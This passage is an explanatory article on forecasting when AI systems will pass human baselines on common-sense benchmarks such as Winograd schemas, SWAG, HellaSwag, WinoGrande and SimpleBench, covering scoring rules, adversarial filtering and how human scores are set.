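# Forecasting when AI will surpass human performance on common-sense reasoning benchmarks

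## What a forecast about a common-sense benchmark claims

A common-sense benchmark is a fixed set of questions about everyday objects, events and people that researchers use to score AI systems. Most adults answer the questions easily. For about ten years, forecasters have tried to predict when a machine would first beat the human score on such a test. In an early attempt, the forecasting site Metaculus opened *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) in August 2019. Participants forecast whether a single language model, a program that learns to predict text, would average 90% or more by May 2020 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks, some of which test common sense. The 74 participants thought it likely, but it did not happen.

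The 90% mark was just above the human score. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) estimated in *SuperGLUE* that people average 89.8 on the eight tasks, while the best program they had built themselves scored 71.5. The Metaculus crowd was therefore forecasting roughly whether machines would overtake people by May 2020, although a model that scored 89.9 would have beaten the human score and the question would still have resolved No.

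### Common sense as a list of questions

AI researchers use "common sense" for the background knowledge that people share and hardly ever state. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, a plan for the US defence research agency DARPA, Gunning (2018) included an understanding of how physical things behave and why people act as they do, along with the facts an average adult knows. For example, anyone can tell whether an elephant fits through a doorway, or that "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" doesn't mean the canyon was in the air. Such knowledge is hard to write down for a machine because people don't spell it out.

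The boundaries of common sense are unclear, so a forecast about a common-sense benchmark is a forecast about that benchmark's questions, some of which may test other kinds of knowledge. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the definitions in use and found that most papers presenting a common-sense dataset give no defining features of common sense. It then classified samples of questions from two popular benchmarks. About 27% (±9 points) of the sample from CommonsenseQA and about 56% (±10 points) of the sample from its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0, tested other kinds of knowledge, such as whether electrons are smaller than mesons. The language models tested scored 4 to 7 points lower on the common-sense questions than on the rest.

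*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) gives a clear example of a question that tests common sense. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two versions have the same grammar and nearly all the same words, so word order and the tendency of certain words to occur together give a program little help. The program has to know that a thing fits in a container only if the container is larger. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who came up with an early one.

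Levesque and colleagues offered their schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a hidden partner by text and tries to tell whether it is a person. They objected that the machine has to pretend to be somebody, that it can dodge hard questions with jokes, and that two judges can read the same transcript and disagree. Each schema question has two fixed answers, so a program can't dodge it and a computer can grade it. A program can still guess, but Levesque and colleagues thought 50 questions were enough to rule this out. The arithmetic supports them, since somebody who tosses a coin for each of 50 two-option questions gets 45 or more right about twice in a billion tries.

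Fixed answers also suited how the field came to organise itself. Gunning's plan relied on large sets of crowd-written questions, automatic scoring and a public leaderboard. A leaderboard makes forecasting practical because people who disagree about intelligence can still agree on the top score.

### What goes into a score

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Interpreting it requires knowing the expected score from random guessing, which is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and 20% with five, as in CommonsenseQA. An accuracy of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on a test with two options, but half of the way on a test with five.

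Sometimes a program can beat chance without understanding anything. SuperGLUE includes a version of the Winograd task with two possible answers, but one answer is more common than the other, and Wang and colleagues found that always choosing it earns 65.1%. BERT, a well-known language model of the time, got 64.3%. (SuperGLUE's overall score gives each of the eight tasks equal weight, and a few of them use other measures alongside or instead of accuracy.)

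The human baseline is the score that a benchmark's makers or later researchers publish as human performance, and it depends on who was tested and how. For several SuperGLUE tasks, Wang and colleagues paid crowdworkers (people who do small jobs online) to answer a sample of the test after a short training phase. For the other tasks, they took figures from earlier papers. The human scores average 89.8, but they range from 100 on a task about cause and effect to 80 on one about word meanings, and the score on one of the reading tasks is lower still.

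A crossing is the first time an eligible AI system scores above the human baseline. GLUE had a human baseline of 87.1, and by early July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE came out, the best system scored 88.4. Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE had little room left to measure progress, so they created SuperGLUE as its successor. A benchmark is called saturated once top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems.

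What a forecast claims also depends on how the testers prepare the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguishes fine-tuning from few-shot testing. Fine-tuning trains the model further on example questions from the benchmark, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and changes its weights, the numbers inside the model. In few-shot testing, the weights stay the same, and the model sees worked examples in its prompt, the text it receives before answering. GPT-3 usually received between 10 and 100 examples.

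Fine-tuning tends to give higher scores, but Brown and colleagues warned that it can make the comparison with people unfair, since a model may learn quirks of the question set, such as a phrase that happens to signal the right answer. They thought a single example, or sometimes instructions with no example, came closest to what a person is given. SuperGLUE's leaderboard accepted any method, so fine-tuned models counted there. A forecaster thinking of few-shot scores would have been forecasting a different and probably later event.

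A model can also see the test beforehand by accident. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, and it is hard to avoid when the data is a large part of the web. Brown and colleagues tried to filter such overlaps out of GPT-3's data, but a bug let some through, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Finally, a model can answer straight away or reason first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts containing examples in which a few written steps came before the answer. In one example, the question was whether a pear would sink in water. The answer was no, because a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so it would float. Large models given such examples wrote out their own steps. With this method, Google's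 model PaLM reached 75.6% on StrategyQA, a benchmark of similar questions, where the previous best was 69.4%. The method made hardly any difference on CommonsenseQA.

PaLM achieved that result without retraining. This makes forecasting harder, because an existing model's score can jump when somebody finds a better way to prompt it, and a trend drawn through older scores doesn't predict the jump. Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting shows only a lower bound on what a model can do.

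### One belief in three forms

Metaculus lists three common types of forecasting question, and all three have been used for SuperGLUE. The 2019 yes/no question called for the probability that something happens by a date. Barnett (2020), in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, called for a probability distribution over the possible dates of that event. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020) called for a distribution over the best score on a fixed day. Forecasters enter one number between 0.1% and 99.9% for a yes/no question and shape a curve for the other two types. The site publishes a community prediction, which is the median of all participants' forecasts with more weight on recent ones.

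These look like different claims, but a single belief can produce all three. Here is an invented case. A benchmark has a human baseline of 85%, the best system today is at 70%, and a forecaster believes the following about the highest score that any eligible system will have reached:

| By the end of | 80% or lower | above 80%, up to 85% | above 85% (crossing) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
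| 2028 | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| 2029 | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The row for 2027 is a distribution over the best score on one date. Its median, the value with half the probability on either side, is a little under 82%. The last column, read downwards, is a distribution over crossing dates, with 30% by the end of 2027, another 35% during 2028, 20% during 2029, and 15% for later or never. The median date falls in late July 2028 if the probability for 2028 is spread evenly over its months. Each cell in the last column is also a yes/no forecast. The same forecaster could therefore answer "about 82% at the end of 2027", "July 2028" or "30% by the end of 2027", and all three answers would be consistent.

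In symbols, let *S*(*t*) be the highest score up to date *t*, *h* the human baseline and *T* the date of the crossing. The crossing has happened by *t* exactly when the record stands above the baseline, so

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*S*(*t*) > *h*).

This works because a record score never goes down. It stops working if the benchmark's owners change the questions or revise the human baseline, so a forecaster has to allow for that possibility separately.

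A probability for one date, by contrast, does not determine the probabilities for other dates. Somebody who says only "30% by the end of 2027" may expect the crossing in early 2028 or may doubt that it will come before 2040. A score forecast for one date has the same limitation, since it fixes only one point on the curve of crossing dates. Comparing two forecasters who answered different kinds of question therefore requires assuming beliefs that at least one of them never stated.

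### Keeping score

When the date arrives, the forecast needs a mark. The simplest common one goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted a rule that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. For a yes/no question the Brier score is

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take an 85% forecast of an event that does not happen, which is where the Metaculus crowd stood on SuperGLUE: (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225. Had the event happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.0225. For comparison, Metaculus, in an analysis of its own AI questions, notes that someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33. (Brier's original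 formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 and the SuperGLUE miss would cost 1.445.)

Why does this reward honesty? Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *f*. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first term is smallest, at zero, when *f* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

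Other rules share this property. Metaculus ranks its forecasters by a logarithmic rule, which penalizes near-certain forecasts much more harshly when they are wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of moving from 99% to 99.9%, which gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

Averaging the Brier scores for every yes/no question that a distribution implies gives a score for the whole distribution, which statisticians call the continuous ranked probability score. Suppose the crossing in the invented case comes in the autumn of 2028. The forecaster gave probabilities of 30%, 65% and 85% that it would happen by the three dates in the table. It had not happened by the first date but had by the other two, so the squared errors are 0.09, 0.1225 and 0.0225, and their average is about 0.08. A full calculation would use every date.

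A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their forecasts imply, so about 85% of the events they put at 85% come true. One bad score proves little, because a calibrated forecaster should still expect to miss about 15% of those events. Checking calibration takes many settled questions, and a forecaster can pass while knowing very little, for instance by giving every event a probability equal to the average frequency of such events.

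A forecast of when AI will surpass human performance on a benchmark depends on five things. The first is the test and what its questions measure. The second is the human baseline, which depends on who took the test and how. The third is the wording of the forecasting question, especially its resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. The fourth is the trend that the forecaster extends, using either the dates of past scores or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The fifth is the judgement of the person or crowd who weighs all this and chooses a probability. A Brier score combines the errors in all five, so the 0.7225 on SuperGLUE does not by itself show where the crowd went wrong.

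## The tests and when AI passed the human score on each

Researchers published at least nine well-known common-sense benchmarks between 2011 and 2024, several of them because machines were already doing well on an earlier one. A forecaster needs to know how the researchers wrote the questions, because the method affects how badly machines do at first. It also affects whether the gap between machines and people reflects missing common sense or only the weaknesses of the particular model used to pick the questions.

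### Winograd schemas and the contest of 2016

Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 with eighteen schemas. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the others in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and producing about three a day, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). In one of his schemas, a sack of potatoes lies above a bag of flour, "so it had to be moved first", and "it" means the potatoes. Changing "above" to "below" makes "it" mean the flour. The collection grew to 150 schemas, and researchers usually use WSC273, a version with 273 sentences and two options for each.

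Davis couldn't go faster because both versions of a sentence have to sound natural and neither may contain a word that gives the answer away. One abandoned attempt began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and then called some of "them" either foolish or worthless. It failed because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". Other researchers later found that 37 sentences in WSC273 can still be solved with simple word statistics. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more than about repairing trees.

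The challenge was held as a contest once, in 2016, with cash prizes from the software company Nuance Communications. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz) set out the rules beforehand, with two rounds of at least 60 questions. The first round used ordinary ambiguous pronouns, most of them from books and news stories. In one example, Mariano falls and lies stunned, Castello kneels by his side and raises "his head", and the program has to say whose head it is. The organisers saved real Winograd schemas for the second round because they were scarce and would have been used up on programs that had no chance.

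To reach the second round or win a prize, a program had to score at least 90% and be no more than three points below the rate at which human annotators agreed. The organisers tested every question beforehand on at least three adults, each of whom had to get at least 90% of the questions right.

The contest took place on 11 July 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz list four contestants on their web page about the challenge, while Kocijan and colleagues count six systems. The best system, from Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, answered 35 of 60 two-option problems correctly (58%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. Nobody won a prize, the organisers cancelled the second round, and the contest never ran again.

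Forecasters had little to extrapolate from for two more years. In 2018 a rule-based program scored 57.1%, which Kocijan and colleagues identify as the first better-than-chance result on the whole of WSC273. Language models then raised the score to 63.7% in 2018, 70.7% in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, 72.5% in May 2019 with a version of BERT, and 90.1% that November with a version of RoBERTa, a similar model. Most of the rise from chance to 90% therefore took less than two years, after seven years of almost no progress.

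In April 2011 the language researcher Ed Hovy made an informal forecast that proved fairly accurate. He told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan, who built the 72.5% system, was a graduate student at the time.

A score of 90.1% is higher than some published human scores and lower than others. Human scores for WSC273 or parts of it range from 86.5% to 96.5%, and the one most often compared with AI systems is 92.1%. None of the systems in the 2022 survey scores above 92.1%, even though the survey's title calls the challenge defeated.

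### SWAG and adversarial filtering

A few hundred sentences are enough to test a program but too few to fine-tune one. Researchers who wanted tens of thousands of questions turned to crowdworkers. But people who write wrong answers fall into habits of length, tone and word choice, and a program can learn these patterns, called annotation artifacts, instead of the subject. On one earlier test, programs did well at choosing the right ending for a short story without reading the story.

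In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to get around this by having one machine write the wrong answers and another select them. Their test appeared in August 2018 and has 113,000 questions with four options each. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one wrong ending, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The openings come from captions of consecutive moments in videos, so the right ending is usually what happened next.

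They chose the wrong endings by adversarial filtering, which means building a test by discarding whatever an existing model handles easily. It works like this:

1. A language model writes 1,023 possible endings for each caption. Most are on topic but make little physical sense. Nine of them become the question's provisional wrong answers.
2. The researchers split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
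3. They train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from machine-written ones. The classifier works mostly from style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text is.
4. In the other 20%, they look for wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. These are the easy ones. They replace two per question with endings from the pool that the classifier finds more convincing.
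5. They make a new random split, train the classifier again, and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.

The classifier's accuracy dropped from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then rated the real ending and five of the surviving machine-written ones for each question as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The researchers kept a question if the real ending was among those two, which happened about 74% of the time.

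This procedure removes the clues that one kind of classifier can use, but it doesn't protect against a better classifier. The best model at SWAG's release scored 59.2%. In October 2018, two months later, the paper *BERT* (2018) reported that Google's new language model of the same name scored 86.3% after fine-tuning. That beat the 85.0% of a single human expert but not the 88.0% of five annotators combined. Both human scores come from only 100 questions, so the differences are too small to show whether BERT or the humans were ahead. A month later, *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) described performance on SWAG as already at human level.

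### How BERT did it, and HellaSwag

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined BERT's result on SWAG by retraining it on questions with information removed. When they removed the opening caption, so that BERT saw only the four endings, it still got 74.8%. When they kept the caption but shuffled the words in each ending, its score fell by less than 10 points. With both changes, it got 60.4%, slightly more than the best model at SWAG's release had scored on the intact questions.

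BERT could pick SWAG's correct endings without seeing what came before them, mostly because it had learned to tell human writing from machine writing. This worked partly because the language model that wrote SWAG's wrong endings was weak even for 2018. When the researchers reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on that model's endings, but it fell below 30% when OpenAI's newer GPT wrote them.

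HellaSwag, released in May 2019, rebuilt the earlier SWAG test, using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It has 70,000 questions with four options each. In one, a woman is chasing a dog outside and trying to give it a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. About a third of the questions come from video captions and the rest from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

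The writing model is more likely to produce something absurd in a longer ending, which helps both people and BERT spot it. Filtering could lower BERT's accuracy only to about 50% with three-sentence endings, but to about 40% with two-sentence endings. The researchers chose two. People initially got 93.5% of the WikiHow questions right, but only 60% of the questions with shorter video endings, where some machine-written text was perfectly plausible. Several rounds of human screening raised the video score to 94%.

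BERT scored 47.3% on the finished version of HellaSwag, 48 points below the human score of 95.6%. Seven months earlier, it had been about level with people on SWAG, a test of the same kind. When BERT was trained on SWAG and then tested on HellaSwag, it scored 34.6%, not far above the chance level of 25%.

A launch score like BERT's 47.3% on HellaSwag can mislead forecasters. HellaSwag's makers had searched for endings that BERT got wrong, so its score was low partly by design, and the next model would have different weaknesses. But this can't fully explain the low score, because BERT still did better than every other model they tried. A model from the previous generation that had scored 59% on SWAG got 33.3% on HellaSwag.

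### Two tests with human-written wrong answers

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues released CommonsenseQA in November 2018, a month after BERT. It has 12,247 questions with five options each. They started from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts and the relations between them, and gave crowdworkers one concept with three others related to it in the same way. For example, they gave "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which are all found at rivers. The worker wrote a question for each of the three related concepts, with that concept as the only right answer. The answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is "bridge". The worker then added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet and one invented.

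Word association is less help because the wrong answers also relate to the topic. About 15% of the questions failed a check by other workers. The best model, a fine-tuned BERT, scored 55.9%, and people scored 88.9%. The questions are less varied than the size of the set suggests, since ten workers wrote more than 85% of them.

Social IQa followed in April 2019 with 37,588 three-option questions about people's motives, feelings and likely next actions. In one question, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the options for what Alex will want to do next are to taste it, mop up, or run around in the mess. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, found a way to get wrong answers written in the same style as right ones. They gave a worker the same situation with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do *before* this, and used the correct answers to that question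 as wrong answers to the original. For example, "get ready to eat" makes sense as something Alex needed to do before the spill, but not as what Alex will want to do next.

The trick only partly worked, because BERT still got 45.5% on the practice questions with both the situation and the question hidden, well above the 33.3% expected by chance. On the test, BERT scored 64.5%, compared with 84.4% for people.

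### Throwing out whole questions: WinoGrande and PIQA

By mid-2019 language models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the Winograd test. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models had common sense or the questions had flaws. To find out, they built a much larger Winograd-style test with stricter filtering. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 sentences in pairs, basing each pair on a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article to vary the topics. Three other workers checked each sentence, and 53,000 passed.

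The filter, called AfLite, discards whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then set those aside. They used the fine-tuned model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random batches of 10,000 embeddings and checked how often these got the remaining questions right. A question became a candidate for removal if at least 75% of the predictions for it were correct. The researchers removed the 500 easiest candidates and repeated the process until fewer than 500 qualified.

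Many of the discarded questions had a pattern that a person would hardly notice. In one, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is weak. "Weak" fits the unflattering description of William, so a program can choose him without knowing what climbing is. In a question that was kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

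The filter left 12,282 questions, and the researchers released most of the discarded ones as extra training material, bringing the total to 43,972. Each question has two options, so random guessing would score about 50%. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, compared with 94.0% for people. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance.

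Sakaguchi and colleagues also plotted RoBERTa's score against the number of training questions, and estimated that the best models at the time would need more than 118,000 questions to match people. The estimate did not account for improvements in the models themselves. Kocijan and colleagues report that systems based on Google's larger T5 model reached 84.6% and then 89.4% in 2020. In 2021, a T5-based system called UNICORN, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other common-sense datasets, reached 91.3%.

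Training on WinoGrande also raised scores on older tests. The 90.1% on WSC273 came from RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande. The same model fine-tuned on an earlier set of 1,886 student-written sentences got 83.1%, so changing the training questions alone raised the score by seven points. A forecaster tracking only model size would have missed this.

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, November 2019) tests common sense about physical objects. Each question gives a goal and two similar methods, one of which would fail. In one question, the goal is to find something lost on the carpet, and the methods are to put a hair net or a solid seal over the end of the vacuum cleaner. The hair net is correct because only it lets air through. Crowdworkers wrote the goals and methods after seeing instructions from a website for home projects. The test has more than 16,000 training questions and about 5,000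 more for development and testing. In roughly 60% of the questions, the two methods differ by only a word or two.

Bisk and colleagues also filtered PIQA with AfLite, using BERT, and this visibly lowered BERT's ranking. BERT usually beat GPT, but here it came last of the three models tested, with 66.8% to GPT's 69.2% and RoBERTa's 77.1%. People got 94.9%. Some of their "mistakes" turned out to be right answers that needed a web search to confirm, so Bisk and colleagues thought a model trained on much of the web might well overtake people eventually.

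### A game and a short test

Filtering can only remove questions people have already written, so *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) used a game to get people to write harder ones. A player wrote a yes/no question or statement, saw a RoBERTa model's answer, and earned points if the model was wrong. Players got extra points for using suggested phrases. Given "playing card" and "is capable of", one player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". Other players checked the questions, and players lost points for writing bad ones.

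The researchers retrained the RoBERTa model five times, so a trick that fooled it in the first week later stopped working. Over the same period, the much larger UNICORN model's accuracy on newly written questions fell from about 74% to 66%. Questions written to beat one model were therefore hard for a stronger one too, which is some evidence that such tests capture more than the quirks of the model used to build them. The finished set has 14,343 questions, about a tenth of what the players wrote. People scored 94.1% on it, UNICORN scored 70.2% after fine-tuning, and GPT-3 scored 52.9% without fine-tuning, which is hardly better than guessing.

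SimpleBench, from 2024, is much smaller, with 213 six-option questions according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. They include trick questions and situations that require an understanding of space, time or social cues. An invented example might detail how many biscuits Anna drops into a jar each hour, mention in passing that she is holding the jar upside down, and ask how many are in it at noon.

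SimpleBench tests models without fine-tuning. Every model gets a standard prompt telling it to choose the most realistic answer, and the published score is the average of five runs. The human baseline, from nine people, is 83.7%. An AI system first passed it in September 2026.

### The dates side by side

The table gives the best AI score at each test's release, the published human score and, where known, the date AI passed it. "Not dated" means that the works named above report only AI scores below the human score. Those works date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show whether people still score higher.

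| Test | Released | Options | Best score at release | Human score | Crossing | Months after release | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winograd (WSC273) | 2011 | 2 | about 50% | 92.1% | not dated; 90.1% in November 2019 | – | – |
| SWAG | August 2018 | 4 | 59.2% | 88.0% (five people), 85.0% (one expert) | BERT, October 2018, against the expert only | 2 | yes |
| CommonsenseQA | November 2018 | 5 | 55.9% | 88.9% | not dated | – | – |
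| Social IQa | April 2019 | 3 | 64.5% | 84.4% | not dated | – | – |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 4 | 47.3% | 95.6% | not dated | – | – |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | 2 | 79.1% | 94.0% | not dated; 91.3% in 2021 | – | – |
| PIQA | November 2019 | 2 | 77.1% | 94.9% | not dated | – | – |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | January 2022 | 2 | 70.2% | 94.1% | not dated | – | – |
| SimpleBench | 2024 | 6 | below the human score | 83.7% | September 2026 | about two years | no |

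The scores at release are hard to compare because the tests have different chance levels. The 70.2% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 covered 46% of the distance from chance to the human score, while the lower 55.9% on CommonsenseQA covered 52%. HellaSwag's release score covered 32%, the least of any test from SWAG to CommonsenseQA 2.0.

The two dated crossings also aren't directly comparable, because BERT trained on tens of thousands of SWAG questions before its test, while a general-purpose model taking SimpleBench has only the prompt. Combining them in one series of months until AI passes the human score would be a mistake, since task-specific training can let a weaker model outscore a stronger one. On WinoGrande, UNICORN scored 91.3% in 2021 with such training, while OpenAI's far more capable GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 with only a few examples in its prompt.

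The two oldest tests saturated early. SWAG had little left to measure by the end of 2018, and by the end of 2019 the best system on WSC273 was about two points, or five or six sentences, below the usual human figure. WinoGrande has stayed in routine use longer. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes it as a frequent choice for evaluating new language models, with published scores for GPT-4 and the Gemma, Llama and Pythia families. Researchers usually report results on its 1,267 development questions because the answers to the test questions aren't public. SimpleBench still distinguished between models in 2026. Passing its human baseline of 83.7% doesn't by itself saturate it, because a system that scores just above that still gets about one question in six wrong.

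## How the human score is set

SimpleBench's human baseline comes from only nine people. Other benchmarks have baselines from hundreds of people, or use the most common answer among five people for each question. Such choices can change a human score by ten points. On the original Winograd sentences, they change the date when AI surpasses the human score by at least two years.

### Average, majority and best person

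Shortly before the Winograd contest of 2016, its organisers tested their questions on 21 people, most of them computer science students at New York University. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) gives every participant's score. Nineteen of them answered 108 questions about ambiguous pronouns in passages adapted from books. Their scores ranged from 76% to 100%, with an average of 90.9%. At least 12 of the 19 chose the intended answer on every question, so a majority vote would have scored 100%.

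A program that scored 95% on these questions would have beaten the average person but not the best person or the majority vote. Whether it had "surpassed human performance" would depend on which of these three scores the organisers published.

Many benchmarks publish the vote. To see how much this matters, suppose five people each answer two-option questions correctly 85% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes the next person's no more likely. The vote is right when all five are right, when exactly four are, or when exactly three are:

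0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.4437 + 0.3915 + 0.1382 = 0.9734.

Five people who would each score 85% alone therefore score about 97% together. A vote of three such people scores 94%.

In practice, people tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes voting less useful. If each person averages 85% but one question in ten is so badly worded that everybody misses it, voting can raise the score to 90% at most.

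Davis and colleagues list how many of the 19 participants in the 2016 test got each question right. From those counts, a vote of five participants picked at random would score about 98% on average, seven points more than one participant. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored just over 99%. On SWAG, voting added only three points, but the comparison was with a single expert, who may have been better than a typical annotator.

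Sakaguchi and colleagues used a vote of three crowdworkers to set WinoGrande's human score of 94.0%. Three people who were each right 85% of the time would get that score if their errors were independent. The workers' errors probably overlapped, which would put the average worker between 85% and 94%. UNICORN, the system that reached 91.3% in 2021, was below the published human score but may already have been ahead of the average person.

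A vote works well for checking that people agree on a question's answer, but it is a poor measure of how one person performs, since people normally have to answer alone. It can also make the comparison uneven when five people pool their answers and the model gives only one. SimpleBench makes a fairer comparison, between the average of nine people and the average of a model's five runs.

Some researchers drop the answer key altogether and score people against each other. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives each person two marks. Consensus, *C*, is the share of statements on which the person agrees with the majority. Awareness, *A*, is the share on which the person correctly predicts what the majority thinks. The overall score is

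*M* = √(*C* × *A*).

A person who agrees with the majority on 80% of statements and correctly predicts the majority's answer on 90% scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. Each person has their own score, so "human level" is a range, and a model can score above some people and below others.

### The two human scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 has an even wider gap between possible human scores. It is a set of visual puzzles, not a common-sense quiz, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Its leaderboard lists a human score of 100%, but nobody is known to have achieved that, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that goes through the benchmark's technical report. The figure means that, of the nine or ten people who typically tried each task, at least two solved it or part of it.

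Requiring at least two people to solve each task is an easy standard to meet. If each of nine people has an independent 50% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 10/512, or 98%. The designers also used this rule to choose the tasks, which guaranteed the human score of 100%.

The post estimates the average person's score from the same data. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 tasks used for the leaderboard, which is 53% of the nine people per task. With ten people per task, it would be 48%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about level with the average person. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, far above the average person but 15 points below the leaderboard's "human" score.

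The 98% human score listed for the first version, ARC-AGI-1, comes from one person who tried all 100 private tasks. In a separate test on the public evaluation tasks, crowdworkers averaged 64%. A forecaster who compared the listed human scores would conclude that the second version was slightly easier for people, although its designers made it harder.

### Who answers, and with what preparation

The most commonly used human score for the original Winograd sentences, 92.1%, comes from a 2015 experiment by David Bender. According to Davis and colleagues, Bender averaged the scores of 403 crowdworkers, who each answered 40 questions at about 15 seconds per question. If these workers varied in ability about as much as the 2016 students, the margin of error is less than one point.

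Sakaguchi and colleagues later gave the same sentences to their own crowdworkers and got 96.5%. If they again used a majority vote of three workers, as they did for WinoGrande, voting alone could explain the difference. Three independent people who are each right 92.1% of the time would score 98.2% by majority vote.

For CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues picked 100 questions at random and collected five answers to each from crowdworkers who had not helped write the questions. They required no qualification test and did not restrict the job to the platform's top-rated workers. The majority vote scored 88.9%, with a margin of error of about six points either way because the sample had only 100 questions. Zellers and colleagues also used a vote of five crowdworkers for HellaSwag.

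| Benchmark | Who answered | How the answers became a score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winograd (Bender) | 403 crowdworkers, 40 questions each | average | 92.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | crowdworkers, no qualification test, 100 questions | vote of five | 88.9% |
| HellaSwag | crowdworkers | vote of five | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | crowdworkers | vote of three | 94.0% |
| GLUE | crowdworkers after 20 practice examples per task, up to 500 questions per task | vote of five on nearly all tasks | 87.1 |
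| SuperGLUE | mostly crowdworkers, often after up to 30 practice examples | vote of five on most tasks | 89.8 |
| SimpleBench | nine people without specialist knowledge | average | 83.7% |

The human score also depends on which questions the makers kept. Davis and colleagues chose 60 of their 108 pronoun questions for the contest, mainly ones on which people agreed. On those 60, the same people's answers were right 96.75% of the time, compared with 90.9% on the full set. Davis and colleagues warned that this was not a statistically sound measure, since they had picked the questions by looking at the answers.

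Larger benchmarks filter their questions in a similar way. HellaSwag kept the 25,000 video captions on which workers agreed most. WinoGrande kept a question only if at least two of three workers answered it correctly and they agreed that one option was clearly better. CommonsenseQA had the loosest check, requiring a correct answer from only one of two workers, and it has the lowest human score of the three. The checks may not fully explain this, since the questions also differ in other ways. But part of a human score in the mid-90s comes from removing questions that people found hard or unclear.

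### Human vs. Muppet

GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, came out without a human score for the whole benchmark. Nangia and Bowman (2019) set out to supply one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They wanted a conservative estimate, one that people could probably beat with more training.

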